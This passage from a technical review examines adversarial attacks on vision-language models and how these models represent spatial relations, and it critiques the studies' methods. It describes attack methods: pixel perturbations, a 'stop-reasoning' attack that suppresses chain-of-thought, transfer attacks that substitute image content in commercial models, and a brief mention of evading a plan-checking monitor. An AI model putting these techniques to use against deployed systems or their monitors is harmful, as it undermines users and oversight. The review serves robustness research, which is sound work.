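For the noise tests, Shin and colleagues chose four changes that keep the scene's layout intact: blur, scattered random pixels (impulse noise), pixelation and stronger colours. They left out changes to the scene's geometry because these would make the annotated relations wrong. Rotating an image by a quarter turn would likewise make the relation "left of" wrong.

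On Reefknot, all four changes at a fixed strength lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy. Accuracy fell most on multiple-choice questions about perceptive relations, from 74.1% to between 62.2% and 64.8%. It fell by about 2 to 6 points on the other three groups of questions.

Blur removes edges and stronger colours leave them in place, so it is odd that the two lowered accuracy on perceptive relations to within 1.6 points of each other. Something common to all the altered pictures, such as how the software resized or saved them, might have contributed. Passing the original pictures through the same software without adding any noise would be a simple control.

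On MMRel, the changes lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 2.5 to 4.3 points. Shin and colleagues then cleaned the pictures with image-restoration models, which recovered at least half of each loss. After denoising, for example, accuracy on blurred pictures rose from 86.70% to 89.34%, compared with 89.83% for the originals. They chose among the restored pictures using three standard quality measures, all of which compare a picture with a reference. If the reference was the original photograph, the results overstate how well denoising would work in practice, because a real system wouldn't have the original.

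Shin and colleagues report much larger drops on R-Bench, from 9 to nearly 12 points, and say that denoising failed to reverse them. These drops appear to be measured from the wrong score. Adding each one back to the accuracy under noise gives about 89.83%, which is GPT-5.1's score on MMRel. Its score on the original R-Bench pictures was 80.15%. The next table compares the reported drops with the change from 80.15%.

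| Change to R-Bench pictures | Accuracy | Reported drop | Change from 80.15 | After denoising | Change from 80.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 80.84 | 8.99 | +0.69 | 80.06 | −0.09 |
| Impulse noise | 80.35 | 9.48 | +0.20 | 80.18 | +0.03 |
| Pixelation | 80.24 | 9.59 | +0.09 | 80.18 | +0.03 |
| Stronger colours | 78.04 | 11.78 | −2.11 | 77.44 | −2.71 |

Compared with the right baseline, three of the four changes did not measurably lower accuracy, so denoising had no loss to reverse. The fourth, stronger colours, lowered accuracy by about two points. The results therefore don't support the claim that noise severely damages relational reasoning on R-Bench. As of October 2026, the paper appears not to have been corrected.

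Even where accuracy fell, the models may have failed to recognise the objects rather than misjudged their relations. Shin and colleagues don't report whether the models still recognised the objects in the rotated or noisy pictures. Models don't always recognise objects even in clean pictures. In R-Bench's tests, four VLMs were asked to name a marked object in ordinary photographs, and their answers matched the label only 71% to 83% of the time, although some of the mismatches were just synonyms. The study therefore needs the same controls for unrecognised objects as an attack would.

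### Random changes and optimised attacks

Shin and colleagues applied the same turn, or the same strength of noise, to every picture. An attacker would look for whichever change fools the model on each one. Let $T$ be the set of allowed changes, and let $c_i(t)$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly after change $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. Over $n$ questions,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{t \in T} c_i(t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[c_i(t)\big].$$

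The left side is accuracy against an attacker who always finds the worst change, and the right side is average accuracy under random changes. The right side can be close to 100% while the left side is much lower. If one arrangement in 100,000 makes a model answer a question wrongly, random tests will almost never find it, but a good enough search will.

The CLEVR experiments show how large this gap can be. Mouselinos and colleagues also tried random valid arrangements on sets of ten questions where the trained adversary had succeeded, with up to 5,000 attempts per question. The random arrangements lowered accuracy by at most 0.7%, and did not lower it at all for TbD and MDETR. The trained adversary's average reductions ranged from 5.1% to 14.2%. Optimisation made much less difference with Hu and colleagues' wrinkled pictures.

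Random changes are still worth testing because sideways photographs and blurred images occur without any attacker. If accuracy falls under such changes, the model is fragile in ordinary use. Even if accuracy doesn't fall, the model may still fail against an attacker who searches for a change that causes errors.

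## Attacks on written reasoning steps

Many VLMs write out a chain of thought before answering a question that needs an inference, such as whether the cup would fall without the table. These steps might protect the answer, because an attacker has to make the whole chain wrong, but they might also make the model easier to attack, because an error in any step can carry through to the answer.

### Three ways to attack one output

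In *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) tested the VLMs MiniGPT-4, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5 on multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA, which asks for common-sense judgements about photographs, and ScienceQA, which draws on school science courses. They instructed each model to write a rationale of at least three sentences and then choose an answer. LLaVA couldn't do this at first, so they fine-tuned it. All the attacks were white-box and could change each colour value by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale.

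Suppose the question is whether the cup would fall, the options are "(A) yes" and "(B) no", and the model writes "The cup is resting on the table. Nothing else is holding it up. The answer is (A)." The answer attack uses a loss that depends only on the letter. The attacker changes the pixels to increase this loss, which lowers the probability the model gives "A".

The rationale attack adds a second term to that loss. This term measures how far the word probabilities in the rationale have moved from those for the original picture. Raising it pushes the rationale away from its original wording, but in no particular direction, so changing either "resting" to "sitting" or "on" to "under" could raise it.

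The stop-reasoning attack removes the rationale. Its loss pushes the output towards the template "The answer is" followed by the end-of-output token, and also makes "A" less likely. If the attack works, the model writes only "The answer is (B)", although the prompt still asks for a rationale.

The table gives accuracy in percent. Wang and colleagues used only questions that a model had answered correctly with a chain of thought, so accuracy in the last three columns started at 100%.

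| Model and dataset | Direct answer, no attack | Direct answer, answer attack | Chain of thought, answer attack | Chain of thought, rationale attack | Chain of thought, stop-reasoning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, A-OKVQA | 92.21 | 0.74 | 36.22 | 21.88 | 12.02 |
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 83.17 | 1.13 | 56.96 | 49.27 | 22.39 |
| MiniGPT-4, A-OKVQA | 61.38 | 0.76 | 16.06 | 29.06 | 2.87 |
| MiniGPT-4, ScienceQA | 66.28 | 1.17 | 31.51 | 44.40 | 11.20 |
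| OpenFlamingo, A-OKVQA | 34.80 | 3.52 | 11.14 | 10.79 | 4.95 |
| OpenFlamingo, ScienceQA | 34.55 | 3.66 | 34.73 | 28.87 | 20.04 |

On A-OKVQA, the answer attack left LLaVA with almost no correct answers when it answered directly, but with 36% correct when it reasoned first. The stop-reasoning attack, the strongest, took away most of that advantage by removing the reasoning rather than corrupting it. This suggests that the chain of thought had been protecting LLaVA, but it doesn't show that an attacker can make a model reason badly.

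The rationale attack comes closer than the answer attack to attacking reasoning, but its results are less consistent. It did worse against MiniGPT-4, even though its loss includes the answer attack's loss. The extra term probably uses part of the allowed pixel change to alter the rationale's wording in ways that don't affect the answer.

### How much protection the figures show

The choice of questions favours the chain of thought. The A-OKVQA questions were selected so that OpenFlamingo got 100% right with reasoning before the attack, but it got only 34.80% right when it answered directly. The answer attack cut its direct accuracy to 3.52%, about a tenth of the starting value, and its chain-of-thought accuracy to 11.14%, about a ninth. Relative to these starting values, reasoning barely protected OpenFlamingo on A-OKVQA. By the same comparison, reasoning did protect LLaVA, whose direct accuracy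 fell to less than 1% of its starting value.

Part of the protection may also come from the way Wang and colleagues ran the attack. Having the model write a new rationale after every change to the pixels would take too long, so they updated the text only every ten steps. Between updates, they changed the picture until the model chose the wrong letter given the existing text. They then stopped the attack and had the model write its whole output again from the altered picture. If the new rationale led back to the correct letter, they counted the attack as a failure. A more patient attacker would keep going until the new output was wrong too. This problem hardly affects direct answers because they are so short.

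The stop-reasoning attack's advantage may also be overstated because giving no answer lowers accuracy just as a wrong answer does. In two of the paper's illustrated successes, the model stopped before it answered. When Wang and colleagues required one particular wrong answer from MiniGPT-4, the stop-reasoning attack succeeded on 62.84% of A-OKVQA questions and the answer attack on 61.19%. The gap was wider on ScienceQA, where the rates were 64.91% and 49.87%.

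Wang and colleagues report that a defence rejecting any output without a rationale raised too many false alarms, because simple pictures don't need a chain of thought. The attack also doesn't always remove the rationale, as MiniGPT-4 still wrote one in 5.35% of A-OKVQA cases.

### Does the rationale produce the answer?

When the answer attack succeeded, the rationale usually changed too, in 84% of cases for OpenFlamingo, 98% for LLaVA and 100% for MiniGPT-4. This was a side effect, since the attack's loss does not include the rationale. In one example, a model recognised a panda before the attack, but its rationale afterwards revealed a recognition failure. It described a monkey wearing sunglasses, apparently because the model had misread the black patches around the panda's eyes.

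The high percentages are less meaningful than they seem because they count any change in wording. To separate important changes from trivial ones, Wang and colleagues examined 100 A-OKVQA cases per model under the rationale attack. Successful attacks often changed words needed to work out the answer. When the attack failed, the rationale usually stayed the same or changed only slightly.

This fits the idea that the answer depends on the rationale, but the altered picture could also have changed the rationale and the answer separately, because the decoder can still use the picture when it chooses the letter. To test this, researchers could pair the clean picture with the rationale written under attack, and the altered picture with the original rationale. If the letter matches the rationale in both cases, the answer depends on the rationale.

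Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, tried a similar intervention on robot models, which take a camera image and an instruction and output movements. One of them, DeepThinkVLA, writes a plan before it moves. Under a one-step pixel attack, the size of the change in the written plan had a correlation of 0.44 with the size of the change in the movements. But when they replaced the object named in the plan with a random one, the robot's success rate fell by only about 8 points. If the robot had relied on the plan to choose its target, it should have failed at most of its tasks, so it must have been getting most of that information from the image and the instruction.

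Some models write their explanation after the answer, so it can't be a step towards that answer. *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (Yeh, Wu et al., 2025) attacked models of this kind, built on the small language model DistilGPT2. Asked why a woman skiing downhill was "wearing" goggles, the model answered that they protected her eyes. Asked why she was "using" goggles, it answered "to photograph because the woman is using a camera". The explanation supported the new answer with a camera that wasn't in the picture. Neither the picture nor the meaning of the question had changed, so the model had probably learned to link the word "using" with cameras.

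Yeh and colleagues produced such cases automatically by replacing words in the question with synonyms, using a sentence encoder to reject versions whose meaning had changed too much. They then had GPT-4o write a short piece of background knowledge for each question and fine-tuned the model to use it, which made explanations more consistent when questions were rephrased. This method does not directly address changes to the image.

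Their second attack removes an object from the picture and fills the gap with plausible background. The object must be mentioned in the human explanation but not in the question or answer. For example, they removed a table from a picture when the question asked what kind of event it showed. On the dataset VQA-X, explanations scored 43.0 on ROUGE-L under this attack and 47.0 under Dispersion Reduction, which Ma and colleagues had compared with VRAP.

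That difference doesn't show that removing objects disrupts reasoning. ROUGE-L normally compares a model's text with what people wrote about the original picture. Those people had mentioned the removed object, so a model that correctly described the edited picture would lose points for leaving it out. Removing a table also changes what a person would see, so the edited picture isn't an adversarial example.

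### Cropping as a reasoning step

In Visual CoT, the intermediate step is a picture. The model draws a box around the region that seems most relevant to the question, crops it, and answers from both the crop and the full picture. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with direct answering on the models LLaVA-1.5 and VisCoT, using questions about birds, receipts, documents and photographs containing text.

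They altered the pictures in twelve ways. Eight were ordinary corruptions, including noise, blur, pixelation and contrast changes. The other four were white-box attacks that push the vision encoder's output for the altered picture away from its output for the original. Applying all twelve to two models and four datasets gave 96 comparisons.

Visual CoT lost more of its original accuracy than direct answering in 70 of the 96 comparisons, and its average loss was 26.3%, compared with 18.6% for direct answering. But it was still more accurate under attack in 79 of the 96. On the photographs containing text, for example, projected gradient descent lowered VisCoT's accuracy from 68% to 20% with cropping and from 56% to 17% without, a relative loss of about 70% in both cases.

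Xu and colleagues measured fragility as the share of the original accuracy lost, which is unreliable when that accuracy is low. Answering directly, LLaVA got 9% of the receipt questions right with the original pictures and 17% with warped ones, which this measure records as a loss of −89%. Every accuracy figure for the bird questions is an even number, which suggests a test set of about 50 questions, so those results also vary by chance. The direction of the result is fairly consistent, but the exact size of the gap means little.

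The box is a plausible source of the extra fragility. Accuracy tended to fall further when a perturbation moved the box further from the correct region. This correlation doesn't establish that the box caused the loss, because heavy blur makes it harder both to find the right region and to read it. Giving the model the correct box for each altered picture would show how much of the loss came from misplaced boxes.

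Xu and colleagues' repair uses Grounding DINO, a detector that finds image regions matching a text. The repair adds a crop of every region that the detector scores above a confidence threshold, typically 0.4, so the answer no longer depends on a single box. Accuracy rose by 6% on average, and often by more than 10% on documents. The attacks didn't target the detector, so an attacker who knew about it might do better.

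All four attacks targeted only the encoder's output, not the box, so the results may understate what an attacker could do by moving the box on purpose. The results also concern finding and reading a region, so if a model cropped the right part of the table but got the relation between the cup and the table wrong, the experiment wouldn't record that error separately.

### Reasoning about the wrong picture

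Longer reasoning may not help if the encoder has already supplied the wrong content, as the V-Attack result on o3 suggested. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested this on commercial models with a black-box attack called M-Attack-V2. Like the object-substitution attacks on encoders, it makes one picture resemble another in a model's internal vectors. The attacker alters the picture using several public encoders and hopes it will also work on the commercial models.

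An earlier version of M-Attack-V2 matched one random crop of the picture at each step, but the gradients from two overlapping crops were almost unrelated. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from ten crops, which gives a steadier direction. It also uses two extra pictures similar to the target, so the attack depends less on the details of any one target picture.

The same model, o3, which can zoom in on a picture while it reasons, followed the target in 98% of 100 cases at a bound of 16/255. It detected suspicious artefacts in some responses. In one kind of response, it marked the central area as uncertain and zoomed in on it, but its final description still resembled the target. A model can therefore detect that a picture looks odd without recovering what it originally showed.

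Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort had no clear effect on the attack's success rate, which was 100% at low effort, 96% at medium and 99% at high. With 100 pictures per setting, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Among newer models, the attack succeeded in 97% of cases on Claude Sonnet 5.5, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 60% on GPT-6 Astra. When the attacker optimised against two additional public models, the rates rose to 99%, 75% and 73%. Zhao and colleagues ran both GPT-6 models at low reasoning effort. The attack had always succeeded on GPT-5 at that setting, so the amount of reasoning probably doesn't explain why the GPT-6 models did better. The comparison is approximate because a different model judged the GPT-5 results.

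These success rates count descriptions that a language model judged similar enough, and the threshold was fairly low, so a success doesn't mean that the attacked model reported every detail of the target. For o3, 71% of descriptions contained at least half of the keywords that people had chosen for the target picture, and only 23% contained all of them. The test measures substituted content, so it shows that reasoning failed to correct a recognition attack, but not that the attack disrupted any inference.

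### Do reasoning modules amplify errors?

Trinh and colleagues also compared three kinds of robot model. OpenVLA-OFT moves without a reasoning step, and DeepThinkVLA writes a plan before moving. RD-VLA reasons without words by passing its internal vectors through the same block of layers 12 times. The table gives the percentage of simulated tasks that each model completed.

| Condition | No reasoning | Written plan | Internal loop |
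|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 96.5 | 93.0 | 89.2 |
| Strong random noise | 89.0 | 92.7 | 14.8 |
| One-step attack, 8/255 | 83.5 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| Ten-step attack, 8/255 | 18.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 |

The one-step figure for the internal loop comes from images made on DeepThinkVLA, so it is a weaker test than the others.

The model with the written plan did much better than the one without reasoning against the ten-step attack, but much worse against the one-step attack. Whether reasoning appeared to help therefore depended on which attack was used.

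The models also differ in size, pretrained components and how they produce movements, and there is only one model of each type. In a better comparison, Trinh and colleagues changed only the reasoning. They switched off DeepThinkVLA's written plan under random noise and found a difference of 1.5 points, which could be chance. They don't report the same comparison under the ten-step attack, so the written plan may not contribute to the gap between 49.8% and 18.2%.

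The internal loop seems to support the idea that reasoning amplifies errors. If every pass enlarged an error by the same factor, more passes would make the model more fragile. Trinh and colleagues tested this by changing the number of passes $K$ and dividing the average change in the robot's movements by the size of the pixel change:

$$\rho(K) = \frac{\text{average } \|\Delta a\|}{\varepsilon}.$$

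Trinh and colleagues estimated a factor of 1.192 per pass, so going from 8 passes to 12 should have doubled $\rho$, because $1.192^4 \approx 2$. But $\rho$ only rose from 48.7 to 49.0. They conclude that the fragility comes from how the model is built and doesn't accumulate with each pass.

However, the attack had already reduced success to zero at 4, 8 and 12 passes. The movements may have been about as wrong as they could get, in which case $\rho$ could not have grown further. Repeating the test with much smaller pixel changes would settle this.

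People can inspect a written plan, but Trinh and colleagues found that an attacker could evade a monitor that checked the plan against the instruction.

### When extra steps help and when they hurt

The best evidence that reasoning adds robustness comes from attacks on the final answer, on questions that depend on more than one fact. Under this attack, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy with a chain of thought was 11% to 36% on A-OKVQA and 32% to 57% on ScienceQA. They also tried the attack on a simple task, classifying ImageNet pictures, where accuracy was 1% to 4% with a chain of thought and zero without one. If the model only has to name the animal in a picture, one recognition error makes both the rationale and the answer wrong. A harder question may leave the model with other facts that still point to the right answer.

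Some of this robustness could come from the language prior, because a model that writes several sentences about a science question may work out the answer while barely using the picture. Testing the model on the questions alone, again with a chain of thought, would show how often this happens.

Extra steps are more likely to hurt when everything after them depends on one fragile result, such as the box in Visual CoT, or when the attacker optimises against the steps themselves. Extra steps offer little protection against an attack like M-Attack-V2, because the model then reasons from content the attacker has substituted. The stop-reasoning attack, by contrast, works only if the model can be made to skip its steps. Wang and colleagues tested it on models that reasoned because the prompt told them to. Models trained to reason before every answer might be harder to stop, but M-Attack-V2 doesn't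 test this because it isn't designed to stop reasoning.

To compare the two views fairly, researchers would need to run the same model with and without written reasoning steps, and optimise a separate attack for each. They should also record whether the first false statement in each failed reasoning chain concerns an object, a relation or an inference.

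## What the failures show about how models represent relations

Suppose an attack makes a VLM answer that the cup is under the table, while the model still names both objects correctly. This could happen because the model computes relations separately from objects and the computation of relations is more fragile. Other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, however, so the behaviour alone does not show which mechanism the model uses.

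For example, a single process that handles both objects and relations could fail in this way. Let $m$ be the lead that the correct answer's score has over the best wrong answer's, and let $g$ be the gradient of that lead with respect to the pixels. An attacker who can shift each colour value by up to a small $\varepsilon$ can reduce the lead by about $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. The answer changes once

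$$\varepsilon > \frac{m}{\|g\|_1}.$$

If "cup" leads the alternatives by 5 and "on" leads by 1, and the two gradients are equally large, the attack needs only a fifth as much change to break the relation as to break the object. The smaller lead is enough to make the relation easier to break, even if the model doesn't compute relations separately from objects.

Calling relations "fragile" also requires a comparison with objects, because an optimised attack can change almost any answer if the pixel bound is loose enough. Researchers would have to compare the smallest bound at which an attack changes "on" to "under" with the smallest bound at which an equally thorough attack changes "cup" to "toaster".

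The attack may have succeeded without breaking a relation that the model had computed. The model may have guessed the relation from the objects' names. The relation may have stayed intact in the model's vectors without affecting the answer. Or the language decoder may have overridden what the vision encoder supplied.

### Guessing from the objects' names

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) showed that models can do well on standard tests while largely ignoring relations. Its benchmark, ARO (Attribution, Relation, and Order), includes 23,937 cases in which a model is given a picture and two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", and must score the true one higher. Guessing gives 50%. CLIP averaged 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs, and BLIP averaged 66% and 56%.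 Flava scored only 25% on the whole relation test, so it must have been sensitive to word order but usually scored the wrong order higher.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute these scores to how models like CLIP are trained. The models learn to match pictures with captions, and they can usually find the right picture from the words in a caption, whatever their order. When the researchers shuffled the words in every caption of a standard image-search test, or cut each picture into nine pieces and rearranged them, most models lost little accuracy.

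A high ARO score doesn't prove that a model gets relations from the image, though. Many of the false captions are absurd, and Mostajabdaveh and Zhou point out that models can often solve such benchmarks without the image. The ARO results are also from 2022 and cover models that score captions, not models that write answers.

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, tested 14 more recent VLMs with and without the picture. The questions asked where one object was relative to another from the camera's point of view. The researchers then replaced each picture with a plain grey one. They also trained a linear readout, which predicts the correct relation from the model's internal vectors. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percent, were as follows, with 50% as chance:

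| Relation | Accuracy, real picture | Accuracy, grey picture | Linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 82.4 | 49.4 | 84.9 |
| Above or below | 58.5 | 59.6 | 94.1 |
| In front or behind | 31.4 | 45.1 | 77.2 |

The model used the picture correctly only for left and right. For above and below, the picture made no difference, even though the readout did best on that relation. For front and back, the model did worse with the picture than without it, so it was using the picture but tending to get the relation backwards. The other models showed broadly the same pattern, except for the weakest, which was near chance even on left and right.

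The model's above-below answers must reflect more than the default to "above" that Liao and colleagues describe. When they averaged accuracy over the "above" and "below" questions, giving each group equal weight, the model still scored 70% with the grey picture. A model that always answered "above" would score 50%. The questions were the only other source of information about the answer, so the model was probably guessing from the objects' names, much as the frequency baseline for scene graphs does. Such guessing could also explain part of the readout's 94%, and running the readout on the grey pictures would show how much.

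When Liao and colleagues amplified the internal signal for above and below, accuracy rose by about 21 points, but it also rose by 19 points with the grey picture. Without that control, the first result would have misleadingly suggested that the model had hidden visual knowledge it had failed to use.

A model that guesses relations only from the objects' names should give the same answer after an attack that leaves those names unchanged. If it gives a false relation instead, that is evidence against pure guessing, unless the attack acted directly on the answer word. The model may still be guessing if the attack moves its answer to the usual relation, as in the example of the man pushing a car. The false relation should therefore differ from the model's answer to a grey picture.

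Accuracy would be a poor measure of an attack's strength on front and back relations. An attack that destroyed all the visual information would probably raise Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 31% towards 45%, which would look like an improvement.

The type of question also matters. Liao and colleagues found that the same model did use the picture when asked whether an object was on or under a table in What'sUp photographs. An attack on the relation between a cup and a table could therefore disrupt visual information that the model uses, even if an attack on "above" in a street scene would not.

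### Relations that do not reach the answer

To recover left and right from encoders whose matching scores were close to chance, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou compared each picture with its mirror image. If $z(I)$ is the encoder's summary vector for picture $I$, and $FI$ is the mirrored picture, the part of the vector that reverses when the picture is mirrored is

$$z^-(I) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(I) - z(FI)\big).$$

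The subtraction cancels what the two pictures share, such as the presence of a cup, and keeps what depends on which side the cup is on. A readout from the remaining part did better than a readout from the whole vector on all ten encoders.

The matching score fails because picture vectors and caption vectors encode left and right along different directions. One direction separates pictures with the cup on the left from those with the cup on the right, while another separates a caption with "left" from the same caption with "right". The two directions are almost perpendicular, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.079 for every encoder.

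An attacker could exploit this gap. Suppose an altered picture moves the summary vector a distance $\eta$ along the caption direction. The full distance counts towards the choice of caption, but the vector moves at most $0.079\eta$ along the direction that separates the pictures. The chosen caption could switch from "left" to "right" while a readout along the picture direction still gave "left". Mostajabdaveh and Zhou didn't test attacks, but their measurements show that the relation answer can change while the relation represented in the encoder stays the same.

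They also found cases where the relation was missing from the summary vector. They pasted two cut-out objects onto a plain background, with the first object right of, below, left of or above the second. The summary vector almost always showed whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but on nine of the ten encoders it didn't reliably show which object was on which side. The patch vectors still contained this information. A simple calculation on them identified the correct arrangement 81% to 99% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

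Most VLMs that write answers pass patch vectors to the decoder, so the summary vector isn't a bottleneck for them. But spatial information may still fail to reach the answer. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, studied this in ten VLMs by asking which quarter of the picture an object was in. For each quarter, they averaged the decoder's internal vectors at the word that names the object. They then changed a vector $h$ at that word by adding the difference between two of these averages,

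$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(C_{\text{target}} - C_{\text{source}}),$$

and checked whether the answer moved to the target quarter more often than it did with a random change of the same size.

The change had almost no effect on the answer in the early layers and became effective only in the middle and later ones. At layer 16 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, it moved the answer to the target 15.6 percentage points more often than a random change did. Wang and Xu rely on earlier work for the claim that the early layers already contain the location, and they conclude that a model can represent a location well before that representation affects its answer.

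The effect also varied with the prompt. In eight of the ten models, it fell below one point with "Let's think step by step", but all ten showed an effect when the prompt told them to describe where they saw the object. An attack's success could therefore depend on the prompt, even if the picture affects the early layers the same way each time.

Two features of the experiment limit this conclusion. It tested the location of one object, not a relation between two. Wang and Xu also measured the answer letters' scores before the model had written any reasoning, when it might not yet have been about to answer. When they repeated the test in three models at the point where the answer letter appeared, the change did raise the target letter's score, so some of the apparent blocking may be a delay.

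Changing the scores doesn't always change the written answer, either. The intervention changed the letter scores most in Janus-Pro, but it did not change the accuracy of that model's generated answers.

### Where left and right come from

A VLM could get left and right from the content of the image patches, from the position code that the vision encoder attaches to each patch, or from the order and numbering of the visual tokens in the decoder. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* describes an experiment that separates these sources. The researchers left every pixel in place and mirrored only the position code, so that a patch in column $w$ of a picture $W$ columns wide received the code for column

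$$w' = W - 1 - w.$$

They compared the model's answers with its answers to a picture that really had been flipped. The figures below are percentages for left-right questions from the CV-Bench benchmark. The last row covers only questions the model answered correctly for both the original and the flipped picture.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer matches the flipped picture's | 8.6 | 6.3 | 19.8 |
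| Answer with mirrored encoder code matches the flipped picture's | 93.2 | 89.6 | 84.3 |
| Answers changed by mirroring the decoder's position numbers | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Changing the encoder's position code is therefore enough to reverse most left-right answers. The decoder's position numbers seem to add very little while the encoder's code is intact, although the test was weak for Qwen2.5-VL because mirroring those numbers barely changes its computation.

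Reversing left and right accounts for only part of the high agreement, because with two possible answers, any disruption that changes an answer also makes it match the flipped picture. Shifting the code by half the width of the picture changed about 78% to 84% of the answers. What'sUp is a stricter test because it has four options. There, the mirrored code changed "left" to "right", or the reverse, in 72% to 95% of cases across four models. Random rearrangements of the code mostly caused other errors in the Qwen models, though the half-width shift often reversed left and right too.

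The mirrored code affected counting and reading as well as relations. The two Qwen2.5-VL models lost 16 and 18 points of accuracy on counting questions, and reading a single printed word became impossible. About a third of the misreadings began with the word's last letters in reverse order.

These results seem to support the idea that models handle relations separately from object identity, since an object's location comes from the position code and its identity mostly from the pixels. But an attacker who changes only pixels can't change the position code, which depends on where a patch is, not what it contains. If such an attack reverses left and right, it must affect the content of the patches or how later layers combine content with position.

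Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, examined that combination in very small models. Their "pictures" were rows of ten cells in which each object filled one cell, and the captions had the form "X is on the left of Y". The models learned the relation and applied it to pairs of objects that hadn't appeared together in training. Training on more kinds of object helped much more than training on more arrangements.

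The researchers then simplified the model to a single layer. Each token's vector is the sum of a content part $e$ and a position part $p$. If $c$ is the token that summarises the picture and $j$ is a cell, the main part of the attention score between them splits into four terms:

$$(e_c + p_c)^\top W (e_j + p_j) = e_c^\top W e_j + e_c^\top W p_j + p_c^\top W e_j + p_c^\top W p_j.$$

In one of the layer's attention heads, the second term rose steadily from left to right, so this head tended to give more attention to whichever object was on the right. The other heads tended to give more to the object on the left. When Yamamoto and colleagues removed the second term throughout the layer, the model could no longer tell left from right much better than chance.

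The first term, which depends on the object's content, also affects attention. Suppose the position term favours the right-hand object by 2 points, and the content term favours a cup over a laptop by 1. The right-hand object then receives more attention, by 3 points if it is the cup and by 1 if it is the laptop. If an attack raises the cup's content advantage to 3, the cup receives more attention even when it is on the left. The model might still recognise the cup, but this head would give the wrong order.

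Yamamoto and colleagues didn't test attacks, and the numbers in the example are invented. But the example shows how an attack could change a relation without changing either object, even in a model that computes relations and objects together. So an error in the relation alone doesn't show that the model has a separate mechanism for relations.

It is unclear how far this mechanism extends to models trained on photographs. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on natural images, in some cases with a true relation in every caption. Their left-right accuracy averaged 50.0%, which is chance level.

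### A decoder that overrides the picture

Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, argue that the language decoder determines whether an attack succeeds. They altered 200 COCO pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255, to try to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B produce the caption "A coconut." They first optimised each picture against the vision encoder alone, then against the whole model while supplying the preceding words of the target caption (teacher forcing).

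Arokiaraj and colleagues sorted the pictures into three groups. For 38 pictures, the attack on the encoder reached a low loss and the word "coconut" appeared in the model's description. For 9, the loss was low but the word didn't appear. For the remaining 153, which they call resistant, the loss stayed high.

To follow the attack through the model, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to vectors from earlier layers. This gives the rank of "coconut" among the vocabulary's 152,064 tokens. A negative number in the table means the attack moved the word closer to the top. The resistant group's figures come from a random sample of 50 pictures.

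| Group | Change in rank on entering the decoder | Change in rank at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | −5,724 | −3,754 |
| Low loss, but no "coconut" | −2,274 | −3,232 |
| Resistant | −3,619 | +1,580 |

Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the encoder corrupts all the pictures about equally, and that the decoder then amplifies the corruption in susceptible pictures and suppresses it in resistant ones. The reversal in the resistant group fits suppression. But the effect in the susceptible group shrinks between the two measurements, so the figures don't show amplification.

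The way the pictures were grouped makes the conclusion hard to support. A picture counted as resistant if the attack on the encoder failed to reach a low loss, so the susceptible and resistant groups differed at the encoder by definition. The difference in the decoder may simply follow from that. Arokiaraj and colleagues acknowledge this circularity for a separate experiment with a linear readout, but it also affects the comparison of the groups. Only the 9 pictures in the middle group combine a low encoder loss with a description that doesn't mention a coconut.

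The last-layer ranks also don't indicate whether the model will write the word. In the susceptible group, "coconut" had an average last-layer rank of 15,224, yet the model later wrote it in every description. The measurement must come from a point where the model wasn't about to write the word.

Arokiaraj and colleagues report that the rank of "coconut" after "A" was exactly 3,488 for all 200 pictures, both clean and attacked. They call this an "architectural constant" and use it to explain why the attack reached a near-zero loss under teacher forcing but failed when the model generated text freely.

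That explanation can't be right if the loss and the rank describe the same computation. A token ranked 3,488th can have a probability of at most 1/3,488, because each of the 3,487 tokens above it is at least as likely. Its loss is then at least

$$\ln 3488 \approx 8.2.$$

The target has three tokens: "A", "coconut" and the full stop. Even if "A" and the full stop had no loss, the loss of 8.2 on "coconut" would make the average at least 8.2/3, or about 2.7, which isn't near zero. Arokiaraj and colleagues suggest that the attack lowers the average through the later tokens, but only the full stop comes after "coconut". The attack also made "A" less likely.

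A constant rank is also implausible because the model's predictions after "A" should depend on the picture. The model should favour "cat" for a picture of a cat and "truck" for a picture of a truck, and these changes should also move "coconut" up or down the list. An identical rank across 400 clean and attacked pictures suggests that the picture never entered this measurement. The researchers may have accidentally read the rank at a position before the picture, where it would be constant because a decoder's vector does not depend on later tokens, or they may have run this step without the picture. The probability of "A" did change under attack, so the fault probably affects only the second step.

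The decoder may still override visual information. Liao and colleagues' results on above and below suggest that it sometimes ignores the picture, and a decoder that favours "on" for a cup and a table could resist an attack that pushes towards "under". But *Corrupted but Correct* provides little evidence for this. It covers one model and one target, an object rather than a relation, and its evidence from the layers is correlational. Arokiaraj and colleagues wanted to test for causation by copying vectors between runs, but their software didn't allow it.

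### Separating the explanations

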